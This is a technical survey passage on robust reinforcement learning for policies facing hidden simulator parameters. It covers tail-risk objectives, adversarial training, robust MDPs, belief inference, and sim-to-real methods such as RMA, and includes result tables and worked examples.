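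Their stated objective ranks settings by the policy's mean return, but the procedure ranks single episodes. An unlucky episode in an easy setting can therefore take the place of a typical episode in a hard one. Running several episodes per setting would help distinguish bad luck from a hard setting, but would require more episodes overall.

They also found that learning was unstable if ε was small from the start. They suggest that the updates then mostly penalise bad behaviour, which limits the exploration needed to find good behaviour. They solved this by first training with ε = 1, then switching to the intended value.

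The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Each iteration ran 240 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the returns of the final policies over a grid of parameter combinations.

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
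| Random parameters, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean return. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a good trade-off for anyone worried about bad settings. The grid gives extreme parameters more weight than p(θ) does, so the mean in the table is not quite J.

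Reducing ε further to 0.05 lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile. At that value only 12 of the 240 episodes contribute to each update, and the extra noise may outweigh the benefit of a stricter objective.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a hopper policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 while the other three parameters varied. With ε = 0.1, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied in training. On a two-legged running robot, a policy trained with ε = 0.1 also performed well across the tested range of parameters.

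A small ε wastes simulated episodes. With ε = 0.05, the learner discards 95 of every 100. It also still draws its settings from p(θ), so a batch of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of missing a setting with a probability of 2 per cent, and selecting the worst episodes can't make up for that.

### Why the worst episodes can hide good behaviour

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem, called *blindness to success*. A learner that trains only on its worst episodes may never use the episodes in which it did the right thing.

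Their main example is a maze with a reward of 16 points for reaching a target and a penalty of one point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. A longer path avoids the zone. The policy observes only its location, so the guard's presence and the size of the deduction are a hidden θ.

The guard takes an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, so the short path is best for J. In the worst 5 per cent of crossings, however, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path is best for CVaR.

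A standard CVaR policy gradient with ε = 0.05 did not learn the long path. The agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these episodes were never among the worst 5 per cent, so no update used them. In most updates, all of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and each returned −32. The term G − q in the gradient formula is then zero for all of these episodes, and the policy stops changing.

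Greenberg and colleagues call this a *tail barrier*. If the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are all equal, and β is larger than ε, the learner escapes within n updates with a probability of at most

n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²),

where N is the number of episodes per batch. For N = 400, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they estimate the quantile more accurately and so find the flat part of the tail more reliably.

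The proposed remedy, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation), changes training in two ways. First, ε, the fraction of worst episodes used for updates, starts at 1 and falls gradually to its target over the first 80 per cent of training, so early updates include successful episodes. Second, a sampler learns which settings lead to low returns and selects them more often, with importance weights to correct for the change in sampling. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction ε, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most ε times its original value.

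In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both changes. With only the gradual reduction in ε, it learned the short path, which is better on average. It also did not learn the long path with only the sampler. Starting the standard method from a policy trained on the average did not help either, so EPOpt's initial phase with ε = 1 would probably not have solved this maze.

The other two tests had similar results. In a driving game with ε = 0.01, the agent followed a car that occasionally braked hard. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents seen with an ordinary policy gradient. In a server-allocation task, CeSoR learned to run five servers and add more during a peak, while the standard CVaR method always ran eight.

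In the driving game, the standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient, which does not optimise CVaR. This is a shortfall of kind (a), measured on CVaR instead of J. Some of the excessive caution that critics attribute to tail objectives may therefore come from optimising them badly.

CeSoR requires control over the settings and a suitable family of distributions to sample from. In the experiments, Greenberg and colleagues limited the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which leaves some bias. For example, a setting sampled ten times too often should get a weight of 1/10 but gets 1/5, so it counts twice as much as it should.

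### Training against an adversary

EPOpt selects bad conditions from random ones, whereas in *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL) a second agent learns to create bad conditions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force on the robot. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force that opposes the motion of a foot. A robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes should therefore cope with unfamiliar friction and mass.

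The two agents play a zero-sum game. At each step, both observe the state, the *protagonist* controls the robot's joints and the *adversary* applies a limited force to chosen parts of its body. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the objective is

max_μ min_ν E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t¹, a_t²) ],

where μ and ν are the two policies and a¹ and a² their actions. Training alternates between updating the protagonist for several iterations with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the protagonist fixed.

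Pinto and colleagues used TRPO to train 50 policies per task, with and without an adversary. The table shows the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Ordinary TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

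Training against an adversary therefore reduced performance little or not at all in normal conditions, and sometimes improved it. The RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction, which had not varied in training. This supports the idea that forces can stand in for a hidden θ, at least when θ is mass or friction.

The limit on the adversary's force plays a role similar to ε, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

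Training can also fail to settle when the forces are moderate. Suppose the adversary can send a crosswind from either side, so the drone's best lean is either 10 or −10 degrees, and the drone must choose its lean without observing the wind. If each phase of training runs to completion, the drone learns to lean 10 degrees, the adversary switches sides, the drone learns to lean −10 degrees, and the cycle repeats. After each switch the return is 100 − 20² = −300, although a lean of 0 would guarantee a return of 0. Training the drone against a mixture of past adversaries would bring its lean close to 0.

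*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later found similar instabilities. Variants of RARL were neither safe nor efficient, probably because the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover. The best method averaged over past behaviour and gave the adversary an additional, cooperative reward, but averaging did not work well in the purely zero-sum game.

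*Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) tested RARL under worst-case disturbances within a fixed bound. RARL either became unstable or had much larger losses than neural policies designed to guarantee stability within that bound. So training against one learned adversary does not necessarily make a policy safe against every disturbance of the same size.

Several papers propose changes to the game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that treating the players as moving simultaneously can make training unstable and the protagonist too cautious. Its training method accounts for the adversary's response and favours adversaries that are challenging but beatable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards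 randomness in both policies, because the equilibrium of the original game can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from the same zero-sum game and notes that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Alternating gradient updates may still fail to reach it.

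### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory of *robust Markov decision processes* studies when a worst-case objective can be optimised reliably. Instead of one set of transition probabilities, the designer specifies an *ambiguity set* 𝒫 of possible ones and doesn't have to say how likely each is. The goal is the policy π with the lowest worst-case cost:

min_π Φ(π), where Φ(π) = max_{P∈𝒫} C(π, P)

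and C(π, P) is the expected discounted cost under transition probabilities P.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, proposed a method with two nested loops. The inner loop searches for transition probabilities that bring the current policy's cost within a tolerance of its worst case. The outer loop takes an ordinary policy-gradient step under those probabilities. The tolerance starts large to save computation, then shrinks at every iteration because persistent inner-loop errors could make the policy cycle instead of converging.

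The main difficulty in the proof is that Φ has kinks. At a policy where two members of 𝒫 are equally bad, the worst case switches from one to the other and Φ has no gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore worked with a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope,

Φ_λ(π) = min_{π′} [ Φ(π′) + ‖π − π′‖²/(2λ) ],

and proved a form of gradient dominance:

Φ(π) − Φ(π*) ≤ K ‖∇Φ_λ(π)‖.

If the smoothed gradient is small, the policy is therefore close to the optimal policy π*. The constant K grows with the number of states and actions and the length of the planning horizon.

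The resulting bound on the number of policy updates grows with the inverse fourth power of the allowed error, so halving the error can take 16 times as many updates. In tests on 50 small random problems per configuration, the error fell to zero as predicted. On an inventory problem, the method found policies with much better worst-case performance than an ordinary policy gradient did. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, later proved global convergence for a related method that also covers softmax policies, which turn unrestricted parameters into action probabilities.

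These guarantees apply to policies that observe the full state and have a separate entry for each state, not to neural-network policies that cannot observe θ. Robust updates can also require much more computation than ordinary ones. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) estimates that the increase for general ambiguity sets is a factor of order S⁴A³/δ⁴, for S states, A actions and an error of δ. With only ten states and four actions, S⁴A³ is 640,000.

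### When one setting controls every state

Most efficient methods for robust MDPs assume that the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst-case opponent can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. A fixed hidden variable violates this assumption because a single θ determines the dynamics in every state.

Suppose a drone flies to a target and back, and a headwind on either leg adds 10 seconds. A steady wind can be a headwind on only one leg, so the delay is 10 seconds whichever way it blows. A rectangular set also allows a headwind on both legs, which would add 20 seconds. A sheltered route that always adds 15 seconds would then appear safer, although the direct route is faster in either wind.

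Coupling the choices across states removes these impossible combinations but makes the problem much harder. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), standard rectangular problems can be solved in polynomial time, while the corresponding non-rectangular ones are NP-hard. However, the sets that make the best statistical use of data are often non-rectangular. The paper presents a method with a global guarantee and a faster approximate method whose error grows as the set becomes less rectangular.

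Finding the worst case is one obstacle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a formula gives the worst transition probabilities for certain rectangular uncertainty sets, but that little is known about the worst ones for non-rectangular sets.

Without gradient dominance, a learner with an exact worst-case gradient can still stop at a poor policy, just as it can on J. Wang and colleagues claimed that their method converges to the global optimum for non-rectangular sets too, provided that the inner loop is accurate enough. Such proofs rely on gradient dominance, but *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) concludes that this property does not hold for robust MDPs in general, although it can be recovered for rectangular sets that are convex and compact. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance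 in Robust MDPs* (2026) addresses the same question with counterexamples, hardness results and sufficient conditions.

### Robust finite-memory policy gradients

In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a worst-case problem that closely matches a fixed hidden θ. They consider a finite list of partially observable environments with the same states, actions and observations. An opponent picks one environment at the start of the episode and can't change it. They argue that allowing the environment to change at every step, as many robust methods do, can make a policy too conservative.

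The policy is a *finite-state controller*, which has a small number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. The method, rfPG, repeats two steps until time runs out:

1. Find the environment in which the current controller has the lowest expected return.
2. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller in that environment.

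Checking more than 100,000 environments one by one would be slow, so the verification tool PAYNT merges the parts they have in common and then finds the worst environment exactly.

The gradient in the worst environment is a *subgradient*, a substitute for the gradient at points where the objective has a kink. A step along it may improve the return in one environment but make another the new worst case, so the worst-case return can fall. The method therefore keeps the best controller it has found. Galesloot and colleagues do not claim that the method reaches the global optimum.

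They compared rfPG with gradient ascent on the average over ten randomly chosen environments, which corresponds to J with equal probabilities. They also ran rfPG on the same ten. The table gives each controller's worst-case value over *all* environments, relative to that of rfPG trained on all environments. Values below 1 are worse than that baseline.

| Benchmark | Environments | States in each | Trained on average of ten | Trained on worst of ten |
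|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

On the ten training environments, the controllers optimised for the average had worst-case values between 2 and 39 per cent below rfPG's. Both methods used exact gradients and the same ten environments, so sampling noise and missing settings don't explain the gap, which probably comes mostly from the difference in objectives.

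Training on the full list helped most where the list was long. But in Network and Avoid, rfPG did slightly or clearly better when it trained on only ten environments. These two benchmarks have the most states, which slows each gradient step, so the full version may have run out of time under the one-hour limit set for every method.

Galesloot and colleagues also tried choosing the environment at random, much as domain randomisation does, instead of searching for the worst one. On Network this worked almost as well. On DPM, which has the most environments, the controller was far worse and its performance fluctuated widely during training.

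The experiments all use discrete, simulated problems with known transition probabilities, which makes it possible to find the exact worst case. In a robot simulator with continuous states, a learner would have to estimate the worst case from episodes, and that estimate would be noisy.

### The cost of caution

Worst-case training can give up a lot of average performance for a small gain in the worst setting. In the two-peak example, the returns in the two settings are exp(−x²/2) and 10·exp(−(x − 5)²/2). The worst-case return is highest at x ≈ 2.04, where the two curves cross and both settings return 0.125. J is then also 0.125, 94 per cent below its maximum of 2.0 at x = 5.

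One advantage of the worst-case objective is that exact ascent cannot get trapped at a poor local peak, as it can on J, because the lower of two single-peaked curves is itself single-peaked. Ascent reaches the worst-case optimum, but few designers would want that policy because it performs poorly in both settings.

CVaR with a moderate ε reduces this loss of average performance because it limits how much weight a bad setting can have. The hopper's 5 per cent loss of mean return and RARL's results without disturbances also show that robustness need not greatly lower average performance. The same applies to policies with formal guarantees. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) presents policies that did better in average conditions than earlier provably robust controllers and remained stable under worst-case disturbances.

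The loss in performance depends on how similar the settings are. A hopper can use much the same gait for many torso masses, but in the two-peak example the policy must choose between incompatible actions.

Worst-case results also depend heavily on which settings the designer includes. In the spacecraft landing game, an engine too weak for a soft landing would be the worst setting for almost any competent policy, and the policy would learn little from it about landing with other engines. CVaR can have the same problem if impossible settings make up more than a fraction ε of p(θ). Regret avoids it because regret is zero in an impossible setting.

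Leaving a real hazard out of the set of training settings causes the opposite problem, since a guarantee covers only the settings in the set. Data from the real system can help correct the set. In one experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues, the initial distribution of hopper masses and frictions was far from the true values. They ran the current policy on the target hopper, used each episode to update the distribution, then trained again. The policy performed well after 11 episodes, whereas they estimate that TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 to learn from scratch. However, a few ordinary episodes reveal little about a hazard that occurs once in a thousand.

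Memory can reduce the need for caution, because a policy that can identify its setting does not have to compromise between settings. Galesloot and colleagues show this with an agent that must pass an obstacle in one of three possible positions. The agent can't observe its own position but can detect an obstacle in its current row. A controller optimised for any one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once, on average, in at least one of the other two positions. The rfPG controller uses two memory nodes to identify where the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in any of the three. Robohub's article *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes this solution as near-optimal.

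## Letting the policy infer the hidden variable

The rfPG controller avoids obstacles by remembering what it has detected. A memoryless policy can't do this, and no baseline or sampling scheme can recover the return it loses as a result.

In an invented example, each episode has ten steps and one of two equally likely settings, A or B. At each step the policy chooses action A or action B, earning +1 if the action matches the setting and −1 if it doesn't. Its observation is always the same. A memoryless policy that chooses action A with probability x has an expected return of 10(2x − 1) in setting A and −10(2x − 1) in setting B. These cancel, so J and its gradient are 0 for every x. A better baseline would reduce the noise in the gradient estimates, but their mean would still be zero. Running setting A more often during training would teach the policy to choose action A, but J would still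 be 0 when the settings are equally likely, because the policy would lose in setting B what it gained in setting A.

A policy that remembers its first action and reward can guess once, then repeat the action if it earned +1 and switch if it earned −1. Its expected reward is 0 on the first step and 9 over the rest. A policy that receives θ gets 10. Memory thus recovers nine of the ten points that the memoryless policy loses, a shortfall of kind (c). Adding the previous action and reward to the observation would do the same, since one step of history is enough here. Both methods require rewards after deployment, which many robots do not receive.

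### Beliefs and the value of a test

Real observations are usually less conclusive, so a policy may have to combine several of them. The *belief* is the probability of each setting given the history h_t so far:

b_t(θ) = P(θ | h_t) ∝ p(θ) ∏_{k<t} P_θ(s_{k+1}, r_k | s_k, a_k).

The policy's own action probabilities cancel, because it chose its actions without access to θ.

Suppose the leaning drone can watch for drift before it chooses its lean. In each second, it drifts with probability 0.7 in a crosswind and 0.1 in calm air. Because the return falls with the squared distance from the best lean for the actual wind, the drone maximizes its expected return by leaning ten degrees times the probability of a crosswind, given what it has observed.

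| Drift so far | Belief in a crosswind | Best lean (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| No observations yet | 10% | 1.0 |
| Drift in the first second | 44% | 4.4 |
| Drift in both of the first two seconds | 84% | 8.4 |

On average over everything the drone might observe, watching for one second reduces the shortfall of kind (c) from 9 points to 6.8, and watching for two seconds reduces it to 5.0.

The *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest J of all policies that can use the whole history. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, its value satisfies

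V_t(s, b) = max_a E_{θ∼b} [ r_θ(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ],

where s′ is the next state and b′ the updated belief. An action matters both for its immediate reward and for what it reveals, so the best action may be one that earns nothing but improves the belief.

Suppose the policy in the ten-step example can't observe its rewards during the episode but has a third action, a test that gives a reward of −1 and reveals the setting. Testing first and then choosing correctly for the remaining nine steps gives −1 + 9 = 8, while guessing throughout gives 0 on average.

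A policy-gradient learner may fail to discover this. Let q be the probability of testing at the first step and f the probability of following the result at each later step. A policy that doesn't test can only guess, so

J = q (9(2f − 1) − 1).

Early in training f is about ½, so a test loses a point and brings no benefit. The slope of J is then −1 with respect to q and 18q with respect to f. If exact gradient ascent on these two probabilities starts with q above 1/18, the learner learns to use the result before it stops testing, and J rises to 8. If q starts below 1/18, the learner stops testing and J stays at 0. Memory therefore raises the best achievable J but also adds a suboptimal point where learning can stop.

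### Uncertainty left by a limited training set

A policy that observes the whole state may still have something to infer. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through every window, which works 95 per cent of the time. In the training zoos it learns to read each map perfectly, so peeking is never the best strategy there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5 per cent of the time, and peeking would then be better.

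The paper models this as an *epistemic POMDP*, in which the hidden variable is the environment M itself, with probability P(M | D) after training data D. If the prior over environments is correct, the policy's expected return at test time is

E_{M∼P(M|D)} [ J_M(π) ],

where J_M(π) is its return in M. This is the averaged objective again, with M in place of θ.

In an experiment on sequential image classification, an agent guessed the label of a clothing image until it was right and lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard value-based learner gave the same answer every time, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. The best policy eliminates wrong labels one by one, while the best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct.

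For example, suppose one label has probability 0.9 and another 0.1. Elimination makes an average of 0.1 wrong guesses per episode. The best memoryless policy chooses the labels with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and averages 0.6 wrong guesses. A policy that always chooses the likelier label guesses forever in 10% of episodes.

The paper also proves that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in *every* possible environment. The test in the ten-step example is such an action, because a policy that knew the setting would never run it.

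The paper's practical method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, it beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's test return fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. The theory behind LEEP covers memoryless policies, so its gains probably come from acting more randomly where the four policies disagree rather than from inference during an episode.

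Drawing new simulator settings throughout training reduces this uncertainty. The uncertainty remains if the designer trains on a small, fixed sample of settings, or if the real system differs from everything in the simulator.

### Recurrent policies

The most direct way to add inference is to give the policy a memory and train it on the task's reward. Peng and colleagues did this for the arm that pushes a puck. At each step, the policy's LSTM received the current state and the previous action. They gave the LSTM no training target for what to remember, although they gave the critic the simulator's parameters. The table compares this policy with three others.

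| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the physical arm | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The LSTM's advantage over a short history was larger on the physical arm than in simulation. The short history's eight steps cover only about a third of a second, so the policy using it may have lost evidence about the puck's friction soon after touching the puck. But with so few physical trials, the LSTM's lead over either randomised alternative is only about one and a half standard errors.

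The LSTM policy also succeeded in 91 per cent of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the puck, a change it had not trained on. Despite its memory, the policy still needed randomisation during training. Success on the physical arm fell to 25 per cent when training left out simulated sensor noise, and to 29 per cent when training used a fixed interval between actions.

A policy can benefit from memory without explicitly identifying its setting. The controller from Fujinami and colleagues, u_t = −0.21 x_{t−1}, stabilises two opposite systems with one fixed rule. The previous state tends to have the same sign as the current one in one system and the opposite sign in the other, so the rule pushes in the right direction in both.

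### Estimating the parameters

Another design separates inference from control. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) first used TRPO to train a *universal policy* that received the state and the true θ. They then trained a second network, with a squared-error loss, to predict θ from the last three steps of motion. After deployment, the policy receives this prediction instead of the true value.

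At first the combination did much worse than the policy with the true θ. The identifier had trained only on motion produced by the policy when it was given the true θ. When the identifier made an error, the policy acted on the wrong θ and produced motion unlike the training data, which led to further errors. Yu and colleagues then ran the policy on the identifier's predictions, labelled the resulting motion with the true θ and retrained the identifier. After three to five rounds, the combination performed nearly as well as the policy with the true θ.

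Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, each with one to four unknown quantities, such as a hopper's ground friction or the mass of a block to throw. On a cart-pole task outside the training range, the policy did better with the estimated values than with the true ones. They suggest that the identifier had learned to switch between familiar behaviours. They had not tried the method on a physical robot, and they describe estimating many parameters at once as an unsolved problem.

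A single estimate also discards the uncertainty in the belief. A network trained with squared error predicts the average of the plausible values, which may not match any real setting. In the two-peak example, an identifier with no evidence would predict an average best action of 1, which is the same poor compromise that merging the two specialists produces.

Oversampling a rare setting distorts the estimate too, because the identifier learns how common each setting was in training. Weighting the identifier's loss by p(θ)/q(θ) would correct this.

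### A teacher that receives θ

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, addressed the problem of many parameters with a teacher and a student. The method, rapid motor adaptation, controls a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. Training has two stages:

1. PPO trains a base policy that receives the robot's state, its previous action and a code z. An encoder network compresses 17 properties of the robot and the ground, including load, friction and motor strength, into the eight numbers of z. The policy and the encoder learn together from the task's reward.
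2. An adaptation network learns to predict z from the last half second of states and actions. As in Yu and colleagues' method, it trains on motion that its own predictions produced.

The robot then walks with the predicted z. The table shows each controller's success rate in simulation, over three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

| Controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true z | 76.2% |
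| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation without z | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimate of the original parameters | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation network switched off | 52.1% |

RMA closed 80 per cent of the gap between ordinary domain randomisation and the policy with the true z. Estimating the parameters themselves worked less well than ignoring them. Kumar and colleagues point out that different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's motion, which makes them impossible to tell apart. The code z only has to contain what the policy needs to choose an action.

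In these tests, the simulator redrew the parameters about once a second, so the results measure both how well a controller identifies a fixed θ and how quickly it follows changes. On the physical robot, RMA carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. However, most indoor tests had only five trials.

Kumar and colleagues also tried training one policy directly on the history, without a separate adaptation network. It walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation. It had access to the same history, so the learner probably failed to make good use of it, which would be a shortfall of kind (a). In the two-stage design, the adaptation network learns from a correct answer at every step, instead of only from a reward.

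This design's weakness is that the teacher already has θ and never needs to find it out. In the version of the ten-step example with a test, the teacher chooses the right action immediately and scores 10. A student that copies the teacher sees identical histories in which the teacher chose A half the time and B half the time. The closest imitation is to guess at random, which gives a return of 0, while a policy that tests first gets 8. Collecting data from the student's own behaviour doesn't help, because the teacher never demonstrates the test.

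RMA copies the teacher's code instead of its actions, but training still doesn't reward the base policy for moving in ways that reveal more about θ. This does little harm in walking, because every step gives some evidence about load and friction. In the Heaven-Hell task the method would fail, because a teacher that is given the right exit walks straight to it and never visits the priest.

Further training on the task's reward could teach the student to test. But a student trained by imitation begins with almost no tendency to test, and in the ten-step example, a learner that initially tests in fewer than one in 18 episodes stops testing.

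### What theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues help explain why domain randomisation can work without any data from the real system. They prove that it can under mild conditions, and they emphasise the importance of memory. Their proof reduces the question to one about learning algorithms, and a simplified version for a finite list of settings shows how the reduction works.

The gap in a setting is the policy's regret there. A policy that maximises J also minimises the average gap. If it has enough memory, it can do at least as well on average as a learning algorithm that starts afresh in each episode and loses L points on average while it learns. Gaps are never negative, so if the real setting is θ*,

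p(θ*) · gap(θ*) ≤ L, and therefore gap(θ*) ≤ L / p(θ*).

In the ten-step example with visible rewards, L is 1 and the bound is 2. The actual gap is 1, and it would still be 1 in a thousand-step episode. A memoryless policy can't run the learning algorithm, so the argument fails for it, and its average gap grows in proportion to the episode's length.

Dividing by p(θ*) is a serious limitation when θ is continuous and high-dimensional. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that uniform randomisation then has an exponentially small chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system, so the designer needs strong prior knowledge to choose p(θ). If "close" meant being in the correct half of the range for each of 95 independent parameters, the chance would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. Peng and colleagues' arm worked anyway, probably because many of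 its 95 parameters hardly affect how to push a puck.

Learning such a policy can also take a lot of data. *RL for Latent MDPs* proves that, in the worst case, a learner needs on the order of (SA)^M episodes for S states, A actions and M hidden settings. With ten states, four actions and five settings, that is about 100 million episodes. The number becomes manageable if the settings' dynamics differ enough for a history to identify the setting, and either the learner starts with good estimates or the problem meets further statistical conditions.

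*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) presented the first sample-efficient algorithm that needs no such extra structure. The algorithm explores optimistically and uses data from earlier policies to evaluate new ones. A new coverage coefficient measures how well the earlier data support this evaluation. The worst-case bound still applies, so the algorithm can be efficient only when there are few hidden settings.

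These results assume that the learner never observes θ, even in training. A simulator removes part of the difficulty because it can label every episode with its setting. The learner must still learn to act well after each possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

### Choosing among several solutions

If the setting stays the same from one episode to the next, a robot can spend a few episodes finding out what works. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained a policy to solve a task in five different ways, using only one simulator setting. An extra input z, from 1 to 5, selects the solution. The training reward is

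r + α · 1{return ≥ best − ε} · (log D(z | s) − log p(z)),

where r is the task's reward, α a weight and D a network that guesses z from the state. The bonus encourages solutions that visit recognisably different states, but only among those whose return is within ε of the best known. On a new system, the robot tries each solution for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

The table shows the returns of the five solutions when an unexpected force pushed on a joint of a running robot (higher is better).

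| Force | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Solution 5 was best in training but second worst at a force of 300. Choosing the best solution by trial would raise the return from −424 to −223 at that force, and from −670 to −284 at a force of 500. None of the solutions worked at a force of 900. Across three simulated robots and three kinds of disturbance, the method was at least as robust as a standard learner with one policy or five.

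A diverse set of solutions helps only if one of them suits the new setting. Trying them can also be risky. At a force of 300, trying all five would include an episode with a return of −1,239, which might mean a broken robot. And if the wind changes between episodes, the result of the last trial may be a poor guide to the next flight.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) avoids trials on the target system during training. Its method trains several critics to agree on data from familiar simulator settings and to disagree on data from a slightly wider range. It then measures their disagreement on a small existing dataset from the target system. The method releases the policy only if this disagreement is below a threshold. Otherwise, it widens the training range, retrains and checks again.

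Danesh and colleagues report that their method performed better and was more sample-efficient than the methods they compared it with, both on simulated robots and on a four-legged robot. The check does not identify θ during an episode, and the critics can agree and still be wrong. If the dataset contains no example of a rare hazard, low disagreement is weak evidence that the policy can handle that hazard.

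### When there is nothing to infer

Inference helps only if the policy receives evidence about θ early enough to use it. If every setting produces the same observations up to a decision, the belief at that point is still p(θ), and a policy with memory faces the same choice as one without. In the ten-step example with visible rewards, memory adds nine points because nine steps follow the first guess, and it would add nothing in a one-step episode.

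In two of the three tasks that Paul and colleagues designed, Cliff Walker and Ant, the agent gets no evidence of a dangerous setting until it falls or is damaged, which ends the episode. Memory would therefore not help in either task, and the best policy has to be cautious from the start.

HalfCheetah is different because the reward depends on the gap between the robot's speed and the target. A policy that received its own rewards as input could soon infer whether the target is 2 or 4 and change its speed. It could then achieve a higher J than any policy that has to compromise between the two targets.

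Even when θ affects what the policy observes, the policy may infer it too late. RMA's adaptation network uses half a second of history and updates its estimate ten times a second. This is fast enough for a robot that begins to slip on oil, but it would be too slow for a drone that a gust can flip in a tenth of a second. A wind sensor or a short hover at a safe distance from the gate could let the drone's policy estimate the wind before the drone enters.
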